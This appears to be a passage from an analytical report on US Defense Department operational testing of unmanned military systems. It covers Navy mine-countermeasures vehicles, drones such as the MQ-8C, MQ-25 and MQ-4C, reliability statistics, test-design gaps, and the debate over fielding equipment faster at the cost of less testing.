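Lockheed Martin defended the vehicle itself. Shalal (2015), in *Senator McCain*, reported the company's figure of 117.3 hours between failures, but not the hours and failure count used to calculate it. After the Navy's review, the company told USNI News (*Navy Will Not Buy More RMMVs, Will Pursue System of Systems Approach*, 2016) that joint Navy and company teams had traced most of the failures to maintenance, vehicle configuration and integration with the rest of the package. It also said the system had exceeded its search-rate goals, which may be true, but the search-rate requirement excluded time lost to breakdowns.

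In the shore-based phase, from January to March 2015, the vehicle operated from Lockheed Martin's site at West Palm Beach, Florida, without the ship's crane, wake or crew. It failed seven times in 163.4 hours, or once every 23.3 hours. The two ship-based phases together had 18 failures in 404.7 hours, or one every 22.5 hours. Working from a ship made launch and recovery much harder but hardly changed how often the vehicle failed, so integration with the ship cannot have been the main cause of the failures. Poor maintenance or configuration could still explain failures in both places.

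After an independent team reviewed the program, the Navy concluded that relying on measurements from shore had given it a false sense of the vehicle's maturity, according to DOT&E. Testing from shore did avoid the stress of launch and recovery. But the autumn 2013 tests were also run from shore and gave 31.3 hours under DOT&E's scoring rules, so most of the false sense of maturity came from the scoring.

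### Cancellation

The Navy accepted the review team's recommendations on February 24, 2016, and stopped buying vehicles. At first it planned to upgrade eight of the ten it had, send some to sea in fiscal 2018 to gain experience, and compare them with Knifefish and an unmanned surface boat. Admiral John Richardson, then the Navy's top officer, said that the sensor, the AQS-20A, was "working great" and that the Navy needed the right vehicle to tow it. DOT&E's findings on the sensor's false alarms and depth errors do not support his claim that it was working well.

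Defense Daily's *Navy to Use Unmanned Boat, Knifefish UUV to Replace Troubled LCS Minehunting* reported that the Pentagon formally cancelled the system later in 2016 because of the vehicle's poor reliability. The sonar became a separate program. Congress did not support the funding transfer the Navy had requested for its plan, so the Navy kept only three vehicles in use to continue testing the sonar until the surface boat was ready.

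By October 2015 the program had cost more than $700 million, according to Shalal, and the Navy had set aside another $868 million for 54 production vehicles. The review and cancellation kept the Navy from spending most of the $868 million. Gilmore argued that the Navy could have saved millions more by accepting the reliability analysis earlier, since in 2012 its own mine-warfare office had called an unmanned surface boat a "game changer" and a possible replacement. The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, but DOT&E had reported the poor test results to senior Pentagon officials by June 2014, more than a year before the technical evaluation ended.

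### Tests of the unmanned minesweeper

The surface boat that took over the towing came from another mine-countermeasures program, the Unmanned Influence Sweep System. As a minesweeper, it tows a magnetic cable and a noise generator that imitate a passing ship and set off nearby mines. Gilmore had warned in 2016 that the Remote Minehunting System's problems with radio, launch and recovery would probably affect the minesweeper too.

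DOT&E assessed whether the tests covered enough, but its public entries do not describe a formal designed experiment. They list the following tests and gaps.

| Test | Where it started | Main gaps in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Operational assessment, November 2019 | Shore, Florida | Night operations, turnaround between missions, enough hours to judge reliability |
| Technical evaluation, October 2020 | Ship | The planned launches and recoveries, because of crane problems |
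| Operational test, March 2021 | Shore, Florida | Launch and recovery from a ship |
| Technical evaluation, April–May 2021 | Ship | None listed |
| Operational test, May–June 2021 | Ship, southern California | About half the planned shallow-water mission profiles |

In the 2019 assessment, high seas limited operations and left less time for the test. The testers shrank the operating area to shorten the missions, which let them finish every planned mission but gave them too few operating hours to judge reliability. They also issued an incorrect directive, so the mission planner prepared sweeps against mines with different characteristics from those in the approved plan. DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)* reports that this error prevented any comparison with the Navy's performance requirements.

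The assessment still exposed serious faults. The planning software was unfinished, so the planner looked up figures in printed references and typed them in. Some of the Navy's figures for how well the system swept were inaccurate, and the boat did not always clear as many mines as planned. The noise generator failed during the assessment, and nobody noticed until afterwards. In wartime, the crew might have reported an area as swept for sound-triggered mines when the generator had made no noise to set them off. DOT&E recommended a sensor to monitor the generator's output.

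The Navy approved low-rate production of the unmanned minesweeper in January 2020 based on preliminary results. In August 2021 it announced that it had completed the ship-based initial operational test aboard USS Manchester (NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy's Unmanned Influence Sweep System Completes Initial Operational Test and Evaluation* (2021)). DOT&E reported for fiscal year 2021 that the Navy had not done all the planned testing and had departed from approved plans in some of the tests it ran.

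The public version of that entry attributed the missing shallow-water profiles to "maintenance issues" and the availability of targets. According to Breaking Defense, a version that the Pentagon had withheld from the public also described breakdowns of both the minesweeper and the ship's launch and recovery gear, and said that problems had "prevented the Navy from collecting substantial amounts of planned test data". Maintainers could make only limited repairs because their manuals were deficient, and some repairs needed outside experts.

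### How breakdowns leave planned conditions untested

When a system breaks down during a test, testers lose whichever runs were scheduled next. Suppose they plan 12 shallow-water runs, three against each of four kinds of mine, but breakdowns leave time for only six. If the lost runs are spread at random, there is about a 36 percent chance that at least one kind of mine gets no runs. If the testers finish one kind of mine before starting the next, to avoid having to move the targets, and lose the last six runs, they will have no runs against two of the four kinds.

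Randomizing the order of the runs therefore offers some protection, although changing targets between runs takes time at sea. Testers can also run each combination once before repeating any. With 12 runs in that order, losing the last six would make their estimates less precise but still leave at least one run against every kind of mine.

Breakdowns also bias the results when they are more common in hard conditions. Suppose a system sets off 90 percent of mines in calm water and 60 percent in rough water, and testers plan ten runs in each. The full test would average 75 percent. If breakdowns wipe out eight of the rough-water runs, the remaining 12 runs would average 85 percent, making the system look better at sweeping than it is. An analyst can avoid this by reporting calm and rough water separately, but two runs would give a very imprecise figure for rough water.

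DOT&E's public entries do not specify which mine types or sea conditions the minesweeper's missing profiles would have covered. Its later summary says that the system worked as designed against "a limited set" of the targets standing in for enemy mines, and recommends testing it against threats left out of the initial operational test.

### The finding of unsuitability

DOT&E submitted its classified evaluation of the initial operational test in June 2022. Its main conclusion, given in a public summary, was that the minesweeper was "not operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability. When it operated from a Littoral Combat Ship, its availability was 0.29, well below the Navy's minimum.

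An availability of 0.29 means that the system was ready for use 29 percent of the time. If a ship carried two systems that failed independently, at least one would be ready about half the time (1 − 0.71² = 0.50). If the two shared a crane, a crew and a stock of spare parts, as the minehunting vehicles did, the figure would probably be lower.

DOT&E judged the test adequate to assess effectiveness, suitability and survivability, even though the Navy had not completed all the planned events. That judgment is easy to accept for suitability, because the breakdowns that left the testers with less performance data were also evidence about reliability. It is harder for outsiders to check for effectiveness, because the results against moored and bottom mines are classified and the test used a limited set of targets.

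The Navy declared the system ready for initial use on July 22, 2022, a month after DOT&E's report (Seapower's *Initial Operating Capability Declared for Unmanned Influence Sweep System* (2022)). Early the next year Rear Admiral Casey Moton, who oversaw the program, called the report a "fair look" at the 2021 test but said the Navy had since fixed the faults. He said the Navy had made a correction plan for each problem and had seen "a marked improvement", with no significant recurrences, when it tested the whole mine package in August 2022, Defense Daily reported. Most of the faults came from the design of the test boats, and the Navy was building the changes into the production boats from the start.

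This claim is more specific than the Navy's earlier ones about the minehunting vehicle, and a test from a ship is the right way to check it. But Moton gave no operating hours, failure counts or new availability figure. Without the hours, the absence of repeat failures is hard to interpret. A fault that occurs on average once every 50 hours would be absent from about 37 percent of 50-hour tests, even if nobody had fixed it.

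## Aircraft and mine-countermeasures systems with too little operational test data

The unmanned minesweeper completed enough of its initial operational test to expose its faults. Several other programs, including the mine-countermeasures package that includes the minesweeper, have not given DOT&E enough data to judge them fully. In one case the Navy offered flights of a different aircraft as evidence, and in another the system's faults prevented the test. Other programs ended or changed plans before testing was complete, or put equipment into service without ever running the test. Two Navy drones did complete tests that DOT&E considered adequate, and those tests show what the other programs lack.

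### Two drones with adequate tests

The MQ-8C Fire Scout is an unmanned, modified Bell 407 helicopter that the Navy flew from Littoral Combat Ships to watch vessels and coastlines. Its initial operational test ran from April 2018 to March 2019 and totaled 35 sorties and 192 operating hours. During the land phase, in Maryland, crews had to detect, classify and identify contacts ashore and report their positions. During the sea phase, off California, they worked from USS Coronado against targets on the water.

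DOT&E judged this test adequate and, like the Navy, concluded that the system was not effective, not suitable and not secure against cyberattack. The aircraft broke down too often, its camera gave poor images, the video data link was unreliable, and operators had too much to do at once. But the MQ-8C flew much longer than the older MQ-8B, passed through cloud and light rain without trouble, and never had to make an automatic recovery because of a lost control link.

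The finding came too late to affect the purchase, because the Navy had already ordered all 38 MQ-8Cs it would buy. It had declared the aircraft ready for initial use in June 2019, three months before DOT&E reported to Congress. The program office set up a "Tiger Team" to work on the data link, the camera and the cyber faults. Aviation Week's *DOD Deems MQ-8C Not Operationally Effective, Suitable* reported that the Navy planned fixes before the first deployment.

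DOT&E's public entry on the MQ-8C does not list factors or levels, so it shows that reviewers accepted the test's coverage but not that the test was a formal designed experiment. There is a published factor design for a smaller drone, the RQ-21A Blackjack, which Marines use to scout for ground units. It weighs at most 135 pounds, takes off from a pneumatic launcher and lands by flying into a hanging rope. DOT&E's *RQ-21A Blackjack Small Tactical Unmanned Aircraft System (STUAS)* (2015) reports in full on the 2014 initial operational test, except for the cyber findings, which are in a classified appendix.

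The testers measured how often operators could correctly classify objects using the drone's daylight camera and its infrared sensor. They varied the distance to the target and the angle at which the sensor pointed down, and tested over both desert and sea. Operators had to classify objects correctly half the time at 4,242 feet, the line-of-sight distance from 3,000 feet up with the sensor pointing down at 45 degrees. The requirement covered 1-meter objects such as rifles and shovels for the camera, and 3-meter objects such as vehicles for the infrared sensor. Operators classified all the 3-meter objects correctly. The results for 1-meter objects, with 80 percent confidence intervals, were as follows.

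| Sensor | Desert | At sea |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera | 41% (24–60) | 43% (24–64) |
| Infrared | 48% (34–63) | 11% (4–25) |

DOT&E concluded that the camera did not meet its requirement, but both of the camera's intervals include 50 percent, so chance could explain the shortfall. The evidence that the infrared sensor performed worse at sea is much stronger, because its two intervals do not overlap. The change from desert to sea cut the infrared sensor's success rate by more than three-quarters but hardly affected the camera, which is an interaction between sensor and environment. A likely cause is that the infrared sensor's automatic focus did not work well on an ocean of nearly uniform temperature.

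The Blackjack's sensors had looked better in a smaller test in 2012. DOT&E attributes this to the lack of targets at sea in that test and to the requirement at the time, which did not specify the 45-degree angle. Without the angle, the relevant distance was 3,000 feet, and at that distance operators correctly classified more than 60 percent of the 1-meter objects. Distance probably explains most of the difference for the camera, since it did no worse at sea than over desert.

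The realistic missions flown in the same test exposed a fault that the classification trials were not designed to find. In 28 of 32 missions, ground units asked the drone to circle to one side of the target, where the enemy was less likely to see or hear it. In that position, the drone's fuselage blocked its sensors for 5 to 30 seconds at a time, and operators lost track of important targets.

DOT&E found the Blackjack neither effective nor suitable, mainly because it was often unavailable when commanders needed it, covering 68 percent of the hours they requested. It averaged 15.2 flight hours between aborts (failures that stopped it from starting or finishing a mission), against a requirement of 50. DOT&E excluded one of the three test sites, Camp Lejeune, from this average because the failure rate there was significantly higher, with five aborts in 20.9 hours. Including it would have lowered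 the average to 12.3 hours. Camp Lejeune had a rougher launch site than the main desert location, and the Marines want to use the drone from rough sites, so excluding it favored the Blackjack, though this did not affect DOT&E's conclusion.

### Flights of a different aircraft

The Navy is developing the MQ-25 Stingray to refuel fighters in the air, a job its F/A-18s now do for one another. It will be the first operational unmanned plane to launch by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The test master plan approved in 2020 called for an operational assessment, including the first trials at sea, before a production decision in fiscal 2023.

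Production delays and quality problems at suppliers left the Navy without an aircraft to test in time. In December 2022 the Navy changed the criteria for the decision so that it would use an early assessment instead of the planned one. The early assessment was based on flights between June 2019 and December 2021 of a prototype that Boeing owned, operated and paid for.

DOT&E's *MQ-25® Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* calls this early assessment inadequate for a production decision. The prototype differed from the Navy's aircraft in its internal structure, fuel system, communications and network design. Boeing flew the prototype from its own ground station, but the fleet will use one built around Lockheed Martin's control software. The flights were not intended at the time to support an operational assessment, and DOT&E did not observe them.

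The differences matter because they affect the fuel system, ground station and radio links, all of which an unmanned tanker needs to do its job. Engineers could still learn something about the general design from the prototype flights, but those flights could not show whether Navy operators, using the Navy's equipment, could refuel a carrier's fighters.

The production decision slipped anyway, and the Navy received its first test aircraft in May 2025. That year the program office drafted an update to the 2020 master plan. The Navy rejected the update and ordered a new plan to support the production decision, which the Navy then expected between July and September 2025. DOT&E objected that there was still too little data for that decision. DOT&E approved the new master plan in November 2025, but as of March 2026 it had not approved a plan for any operational test of the MQ-25.

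The Navy went ahead with production two months later. *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026), a Navy article in Seapower Magazine, says the acting Navy secretary announced the approval in May. On September 14 the Navy announced a $562 million contract for three aircraft and for long-lead parts for three more. Captain Daniel Fucito, the program manager, called the contract "a pivotal transition from development to operational reality".

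The MQ-25 had not yet flown from a carrier. In October, Shephard's *US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests* reported that the first flights had covered basic handling and systems, and that trials of precision landing and flight in carrier airspace were still to come. A second airframe was then moving to final assembly (Satam, 2026, *Boeing Moves Second MQ-25A Stingray Airframe to Illinois for Final Assembly*). In November, Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reported that Boeing and the Navy were preparing for the aircraft's first trip to a carrier.

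DOT&E's standard requires an assessment to include the MQ-25's first period of flights from a carrier, so the Navy could not have had a qualifying assessment when it approved production. DOT&E now recommends completing the assessment before the Navy declares the aircraft ready for initial use. The results would still show commanders what the aircraft can do, but they would come too late to influence the first production order.

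The financial risk is limited so far. The Navy plans to buy 76 aircraft, nine of them for development and testing, and the first order covers three of the other 67. Deliveries begin in 2029, which leaves time to fix faults found on the carrier, though fixing them will probably cost more than it would have before production.

### Faults that blocked the test

Unlike the MQ-25, the MQ-4C Triton is already in service. This large, high-flying patrol aircraft takes images of ships and coasts and intercepts radio and radar signals. The Navy needs it partly to replace the EP-3E, a crewed plane that also collects signals. By law, the Navy may not retire the EP-3E until it has fielded equal or better capability.

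The Navy planned to begin the Triton's initial operational test in January 2023. DOT&E did not approve the plan, because faults in the signals equipment made a realistic test impossible. DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton* reports that the faults persisted through fiscal 2025 and that the aircraft's effectiveness in its main signals missions "remains unknown".

DOT&E did let parts of the plan go ahead as integrated tests, which serve both developmental and operational testers. It first approved the imaging and cyber parts, then added the signals parts in December 2024. That month the test team made three flights off the Atlantic coast to assess the signals equipment while DOT&E observed. Testers also collected data during two large military exercises in 2025. The only published finding is DOT&E's remark that faults in the signals equipment still made realistic testing difficult. The other results are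 in a classified report or unpublished.

One missing piece was a reliable way to get signals data off the Triton, which the Navy had not yet demonstrated. This is a problem for a spy plane and also for testers, who need the data to compare what the aircraft recorded with what the transmitters on the range sent.

The Navy declared one configuration of the Triton ready for initial use in July 2023 and had fielded five more by the end of fiscal 2025, or about one every five months. It ran no operational test of the effectiveness or suitability of any of those five. The initial operational tests of the MQ-8C and the Blackjack each took about 11 months. If a Triton test took that long, the Navy would field two newer versions before the test ended.

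The Navy has planned since 2021 to develop the Triton in increments. Frequent updates are a sensible way to fix faulty equipment, but each one makes earlier test results less certain. DOT&E found the imaging performance of the July 2023 version comparable to that of an earlier version, but does not know how later changes affected imaging. It also expected the July 2023 version to break down too often for the Navy's planned pace of operations.

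Blocking a test because a system is not ready saves money, but it also avoids a bad result. The Army tested its Integrated Air and Missile Defense system while it was still immature, and DOT&E rated it poor. The Triton's signals equipment may be no better, but its public rating is "unknown", so a reader comparing the two could easily conclude that the Triton is the less risky system.

### Programs that ended or changed course

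The MQ-8C program ended with questions still open. The Navy added a search radar to the aircraft so that it could find ships beyond the horizon. According to *Radar Integration Determined Deployment Timing of Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout*, an article in Seapower Magazine, the fleet had preferred to deploy older MQ-8Bs that had a radar over MQ-8Cs that did not. The MQ-8C first deployed in December 2021, with the radar integrated, while testing of the new version continued.

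DOT&E's *MQ-8C Fire Scout* describes testing of the aircraft from April 2021 to August 2023. Testers worked mostly from land in Maryland, where the radar tracked Navy target vessels and other boats that happened to cross Chesapeake Bay. They also did limited testing at sea from a Littoral Combat Ship but held no dedicated operational test events there, although the aircraft was meant to search the open ocean from such a ship.

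In March 2024 the Navy's operational test force ended the test before meeting all the requirements of the approved plan. It considered the data sufficient to determine effectiveness and suitability. DOT&E disagreed but did not ask for more testing because the Navy was retiring the aircraft. In August DOT&E reported that the radar version was neither effective nor suitable and that its performance in some missions remained unresolved.

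These conclusions are compatible, because a system that fails at one essential task is not effective, however well it performs the others. Paying to resolve the remaining questions would have made little sense for an aircraft that was being phased out. The follow-on test did not examine cyber defenses, one of the Tiger Team's three priorities, so DOT&E's 2019 finding on them still applied.

DOT&E also did not evaluate the Army's air-launched effects, small drones that a helicopter releases to act as decoys or find enemy air defenses, because the Army canceled the operational demonstration planned for the summer of 2024. DOT&E's *Future Unmanned Aircraft System* attributes the cancellation to unspecified problems with the system, while DOT&E's report the next year attributes it to immature technology. The Army extended the prototype program from three years to five and rescheduled the demonstration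 for late fiscal 2026.

The companies ran the only flight test that DOT&E describes, in September 2024. A drone launched from an MH-60 helicopter, accepted new orders in flight and landed automatically. This showed that the basic functions could work, but DOT&E considered the program too immature for even a preliminary assessment.

In July 2025 the Army moved the effort to a purchasing route for urgent needs, and DOT&E removed the program from its oversight list. The new route lets the Army issue drones to units, learn from their use and issue improved ones, which may suit aircraft inexpensive enough to lose. But DOT&E never evaluated the program, and the change left it no occasion to do so. Soldiers may learn a great deal from using the drones, but the Army may never publish what they learn.

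### The mine package and its missing helicopter data

The Littoral Combat Ship's mine-countermeasures package depends on several systems working in sequence. Besides the AQS-20C sonar and the minesweeper, it includes two systems carried by MH-60S helicopters. The Airborne Laser Mine Detection System looks for mines near the surface, and the Airborne Mine Neutralization System destroys mines that other equipment has found. The Navy fielded both helicopter systems in fiscal 2016 without an initial operational test.

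DOT&E knew little about the two helicopter systems at the time, but both had shown low reliability. A public version of its 2016 report, quoted by Military Times, said the neutralization system "cannot neutralize most of the mines in the Navy's threat scenarios". Two years later, according to Defense Daily's *DoD IG*, the Pentagon's Inspector General concluded that the Navy had improperly declared three mine systems ready for initial use: the two helicopter systems and a coastal reconnaissance sensor, which the Navy has since dropped from the package along with Knifefish.

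The Navy still took every major step toward fielding the full package.

| Date | Navy's decision | DOT&E's view of data on the two helicopter systems |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Declared the package ready for initial use | Too little to write a report on the initial operational test |
| Fiscal 2024 | Planned no more operational tests | Fleet data "not yet sufficient" |
| June 2025 | Certified the package for the Middle East | Fleet data relevant but still insufficient |

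DOT&E said in its fiscal 2023 report that it could not evaluate the package without these data because the two systems are "primary contributors" to the mission. The neutralization system matters most because it is the only component listed as ready that destroys individual mines once the sonar or laser has located them. A second mine-destroying system, Barracuda, is still in development.

Suppose the sonar finds 90 percent of the mines in an area, and tests have narrowed the neutralizer's success rate only to between 30 and 90 percent. The package would clear between 27 and 81 percent of the mines. More sonar tests would do little to narrow that range.

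The Navy tried to fill the gap with data from helicopter crews using the systems in the fleet. DOT&E does not say what these data lacked. Fleet data can work well for measuring reliability. During the Blackjack's test year, a detachment on combat operations sent daily reports on about 995 flight hours, which gave DOT&E useful evidence about breakdowns. Fleet data are much weaker for measuring detection, because a crew that finds nothing in real operations usually cannot tell whether the water was clear. On a test range, testers know where every mine shape lies and can count the ones a system misses.

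The Navy also did not run the cyber test it had planned for fiscal 2024 because the equipment was unavailable, and DOT&E reported that the money for the test expired at the end of the year. A Navy team later tested the cyber defenses aboard USS Canberra, but the scope was too narrow for a full evaluation.

In its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E still urged the Navy to fund and schedule tests of the two helicopter systems. By the next report, the program office had said it did not intend to run those tests or the cyber evaluation. DOT&E then asked the Navy to either update the test master plan or officially state that it was ending the tests. The change suggests DOT&E no longer expected to get the data.

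### The Navy's case and the evidence from 2026

The Navy secretary's June 2025 certification allowed the Navy to replace its Avenger-class minesweepers and older mine-hunting helicopters in the Middle East. It applies only to that region and covers the ship and its package in combination with the Navy's other remaining mine-clearing units, not the package alone. DOT&E's summary of the certification does not describe the evidence behind it.

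There are good reasons to replace the old ships. The four Avengers that left Bahrain in 2025 had each served for more than 30 years, and an Avenger has to enter a minefield to clear it. Captain Sam Howard, who once commanded a minesweeper, told Military Times that the new package was meant to keep sailors out of that danger, but he doubted that it was as effective as the old ships or could keep working as long. A package that cleared mines more slowly might still be worth having if it put fewer crews at risk, but the Navy would need to know how much slower it was.

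Commenting on the 2023 declaration, retired Captain Anthony Cowden said a system could reach initial capability even if it swept only 10 percent as well as its predecessor, a figure he used hypothetically. The Avengers' record does not settle the comparison either. Military Times reports that minesweepers cleared more than 1,000 mines off Kuwait during the Gulf War, but that figure does not include the mines they missed.

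The question soon became urgent during the war with Iran, which had reportedly begun laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz by March 11, 2026. Three Littoral Combat Ships with the package had arrived in the region the year before. On March 16 USS Canberra was in the Indian Ocean, and later that week USS Santa Barbara and USS Tulsa were visiting Singapore. Seth Jones, a defense analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said the United States might have to send its four remaining Avengers from Japan or ask allies for help.

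The ships' absence from the strait is weak evidence about the package, because the Navy may have kept them away because of missiles and attack boats, and a ship in port in Singapore may have gone there for supplies. Their absence also means that those first weeks of the mine threat gave no evidence that the package works in combat. Cowden said that month that it had never been proven in combat.

Ethan Connell, the analyst who described false and missed detections in the California tests, also pointed to practical limits that would matter in the strait. Crews need four hours for maintenance before a mission and about 90 minutes to calibrate the navigation and sonar equipment. The package also has no backup for its lift, crane or tow hook, and a breakdown in any of them could stop the mission. A full operational test would measure such weaknesses by recording how often each part fails and how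 many hours of mine clearing are lost as a result.

The Navy is planning a separate certification for the Indo-Pacific region, where the last four Avengers are based. If the program office keeps to its decision not to test the two helicopter systems, the Navy will again have to rely on fleet data, which DOT&E has so far found insufficient.

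## What reviewers concluded across programs

The shortage of data that kept DOT&E from judging the mine package is common across the Pentagon's programs. In fiscal 2025 it affected ten of the office's 28 system evaluations, which cover every kind of weapon. These totals do not give a failure rate for weapons in general, because programs are selected for oversight if they are expensive, provide an important combat capability, or are of strong interest to Congress or the Pentagon. They do not give a rate for unmanned systems either, since DOT&E does not report separate totals for them.

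### Verdicts in fiscal 2025

DOT&E judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and not adequate in four, which is similar to the record of the previous nine years. The ten evaluations in which testing fell short are not necessarily the same ten that had too little data.

DOT&E also counts its verdicts on the systems themselves.

| Judgment | Systems judged | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, fiscal 2016–2024 |
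|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 11 | 4 (36%) | 4 | 3 | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 13 | 3 (23%) | 2 | 8 | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 12 | 6 (50%) | 2 | 4 | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Effectiveness and suitability look worse than before and survivability looks better, but the samples are small. If the earlier rates still applied, four or fewer of 11 systems would be rated effective in about one year in five, six or more of 12 would be rated survivable in about one year in eight, and three or fewer of 13 would be rated suitable in only about one year in 17. The fall in suitability is therefore the hardest to attribute to chance. Systems usually did poorly on suitability because of unreliable hardware and software, safety problems and weak training. Poor reliability also caused the Remote Minehunting System and the unmanned minesweeper to fail.

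Only 11 of the 28 reports contain a verdict on effectiveness, meaning whether the system could do its job. In eight reports, DOT&E never planned to give one or more of the three judgments, because an earlier report covered the matter or it was out of scope. Even if all eight left out effectiveness on purpose, nine others lack a verdict, so at least nine of the ten reports that were short of data must lack one. The 36 percent figure does not cover the systems in those reports, which may be better or worse than the ones DOT&E could judge.

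### Why tests fell short

DOT&E lists six causes of inadequate or partly adequate testing but does not say how many evaluations each one affected. One of the six, too little data for rigorous analysis, usually results from the others. The table sorts the rest by type of fault and adds an example from an unmanned system.

| Fault | Example | Can better experimental design cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions left out | Knifefish tested in only two areas, both similar to those where developers had tuned its software | Yes, if a suitable range and targets exist |
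| Planned runs lost | About half the minesweeper's shallow-water profiles | Partly, because a good run order limits the damage |
| Unrepresentative test article | Boeing's own prototype used to assess the MQ-25 | No |
| Unvalidated simulation | Tide data in the Keyport simulator that did not match the real currents | Partly, by choosing live runs that check the simulation |
| No operational test before fielding | Five configurations of the MQ-4C | No |

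The Keyport trial was a research project that DOT&E did not review.

Tests can omit conditions because planners overlooked them or because testers lacked the means to create them, such as an arctic range or a realistic copy of an enemy mine. A designed experiment fixes the first problem. No statistical method can supply the missing range or mine, but a designed experiment can show before the test which effects the testers will be unable to estimate. In its fiscal 2016 report, DOT&E valued these methods for letting testers "understand up front what information we are giving up" when budgets shrink.

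DOT&E often approves plans with known gaps, so its approval does not mean that a plan covers everything the system is supposed to do. In fiscal 2025 it approved 87 individual test plans and 28 master plans or test strategies. It turned down one test plan and one master plan, both because of a lack of resources to validate simulations. The office commonly attached conditions to its approvals, for reasons that included too few planned events, intended capabilities that would go untested, and poor coverage of environments such as the arctic and the tropics.

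With a designed experiment, testers can use the same live runs to measure a weapon's performance and check its simulation. In the dispute over the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, DOT&E warned that six shots instead of 12 would be too few to detect differences between the simulation and real flights.

A live test with few shots can miss a large error in a simulation. In a hypothetical case, a simulation predicts that 90 percent of shots will hit, but the true rate is 60 percent. Testers reject the simulation if a result as poor as theirs would occur less than 5 percent of the time at the predicted rate. With six shots, they would reject it after three or fewer hits and catch the error 46 percent of the time. With 12 shots, they would reject it after eight or fewer hits and catch the error 77 percent of the time.

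Experimental design helps least when the test article differs from the production system or when no test is held. If testers had both a prototype and a production aircraft, they could fly both in the same conditions and estimate how much the differences matter. The Navy did not have that option with the MQ-25. When a service fields a system without an operational test, someone has decided to accept the missing test, and better statistics will not reverse that decision.

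### Gaps in testing autonomy

Unmanned systems are among the areas that the Pentagon lacks the means to test realistically, according to *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report. The office wants ranges where several unmanned systems can operate together safely, with radio frequencies set aside for them and instruments that record their effect on a mission. It also wants stand-ins for enemy unmanned systems, and engineers to keep those stand-ins up to date.

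For autonomous systems, DOT&E recommends a "credible synthetic range", a simulated environment in which testers can run a vehicle's real software or hardware. Scenario search depends on such a tool, but making it credible is difficult. The Keyport simulator often put a change in the vehicle's decision at the wrong battery level or time window. A synthetic range with the same weakness would help testers find situations to try at sea, but it would be a poor way to predict how often a vehicle will succeed.

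The office also says that testers need more people who understand software integration and data analysis to collect and process enough data to measure the performance and risk of systems that use AI. A single round of tests would not be enough for such systems, because a software update can change a vehicle's behavior in situations that nobody meant to alter, as happened with Stankiewicz's collision-avoidance planner. In 2016 Michael Gilmore, then the office's director, wrote that more complex and autonomous systems would require continuous testing that combines the developmental and operational stages.

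DOT&E now plans to work with industry on diagnostics built into software, so that engineers can find faults during normal use. These diagnostics would help most with faults the software can detect, such as a failed sensor, and least with errors it cannot detect, such as misclassifying a mine as a rock.

These recommendations list needs, but DOT&E does not say how many unmanned programs lacked a suitable range or simulator, or what providing them would cost.

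### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon's current leaders want equipment to reach troops faster, even if it has more faults when it arrives. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025, in a speech that Scanlon reported. The argument is reasonable up to a point, because troops waiting for a new system have to fight with the old one or with nothing, and testers who count only the new system's faults overlook that danger. The case is strongest for cheap drones that a manufacturer can redesign every few months.

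Program managers have long complained that operational testing delays their programs and raises costs. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) checked this claim against 115 programs that had been delayed by six months or more. Most had several causes of delay, so the report's counts of programs by cause overlap.

| Factor in the delay | Programs (of 115) |
|---|---|
| Performance problems found in testing | 87 |
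| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 |
| Problems in conducting the test | 26 |

Problems with the test itself were the least common factor, and in DOT&E's published summary they were never the only factor. Of the 87 programs with performance problems, 17 had problems that were discovered only in operational testing. Without that testing, the services might have discovered them in the field.

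Of the eight unmanned vehicles in the study, the Remote Minehunting System was almost 12 years late, the MQ-9 Reaper attack drone more than seven and the Fire Scout helicopter more than six. DOT&E lists a problem in conducting the test for only two of the eight, Fire Scout and the Global Hawk surveillance aircraft. A late decision does not always mean late equipment, since Reaper deliveries went ahead as usual while the full-rate production decision slipped.

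Navy programs had trouble running tests in 16 of 43 cases, compared with 10 of 72 for other programs. Many of the Navy's problems arose because ships, targets or the systems themselves were unavailable. A naval test needs a crew and often a ship that the fleet also needs for other work, so the complaint about delay is more justified for mine-hunting vehicles than for most weapons.

DOT&E was defending its own work in the study, and it counted the causes of each delay without saying how many months each one added. More importantly, it measured delay against the planned schedule, so a year of testing planned from the start would not count as a delay, even if half a year would have been enough. The study is good evidence that schedules usually slip for reasons other than testing, but it doesn't show whether the Pentagon should plan for less testing.

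GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) examined disputes between program offices and DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. Military officials identified 42 of the 454 programs overseen by DOT&E from fiscal 2010 to 2014, or about 9 percent, as having had a significant dispute with DOT&E. GAO studied ten of the most serious disputes and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in all ten. The services still thought that some of the tests went beyond what they needed and were planned without regard for their limited resources.

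Three of the ten disputes, over a destroyer, an aircraft carrier and the F-35 fighter, had large actual or potential effects on cost or schedule. The destroyer and fighter disputes involved hundreds of millions of dollars in added costs. In 2011 the Pentagon's acquisition chief ordered an independent assessment, which GAO says found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned requirements, costs or delays.

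Some of the disagreement comes from how each side counts testing time. One program manager complained that operational tests of three software releases had averaged 12 to 18 months. DOT&E replied that the three tests took five months in total in a nine-year program. The manager may have been counting the planning, analysis and waiting around each test, which delay a program as much as the test does. The gap is harder to explain in another case, where a program office said that a new test requirement would add three months and $9 million, while the service's own test agency estimated about 30 days and $300,000.

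DOT&E does not always ask for more testing. In 2014 it recommended canceling an evaluation of an early version of the F-35, because the test would have confirmed known weaknesses and delayed work on the next version. The program's managers agreed.

### Evidence from early use

Supporters of early fielding argue that troops learn things about equipment that no test would reveal. DOT&E partly accepts this and, in its fiscal 2025 report, plans to use data from early versions in service, as well as from contractors' tests and maintenance.

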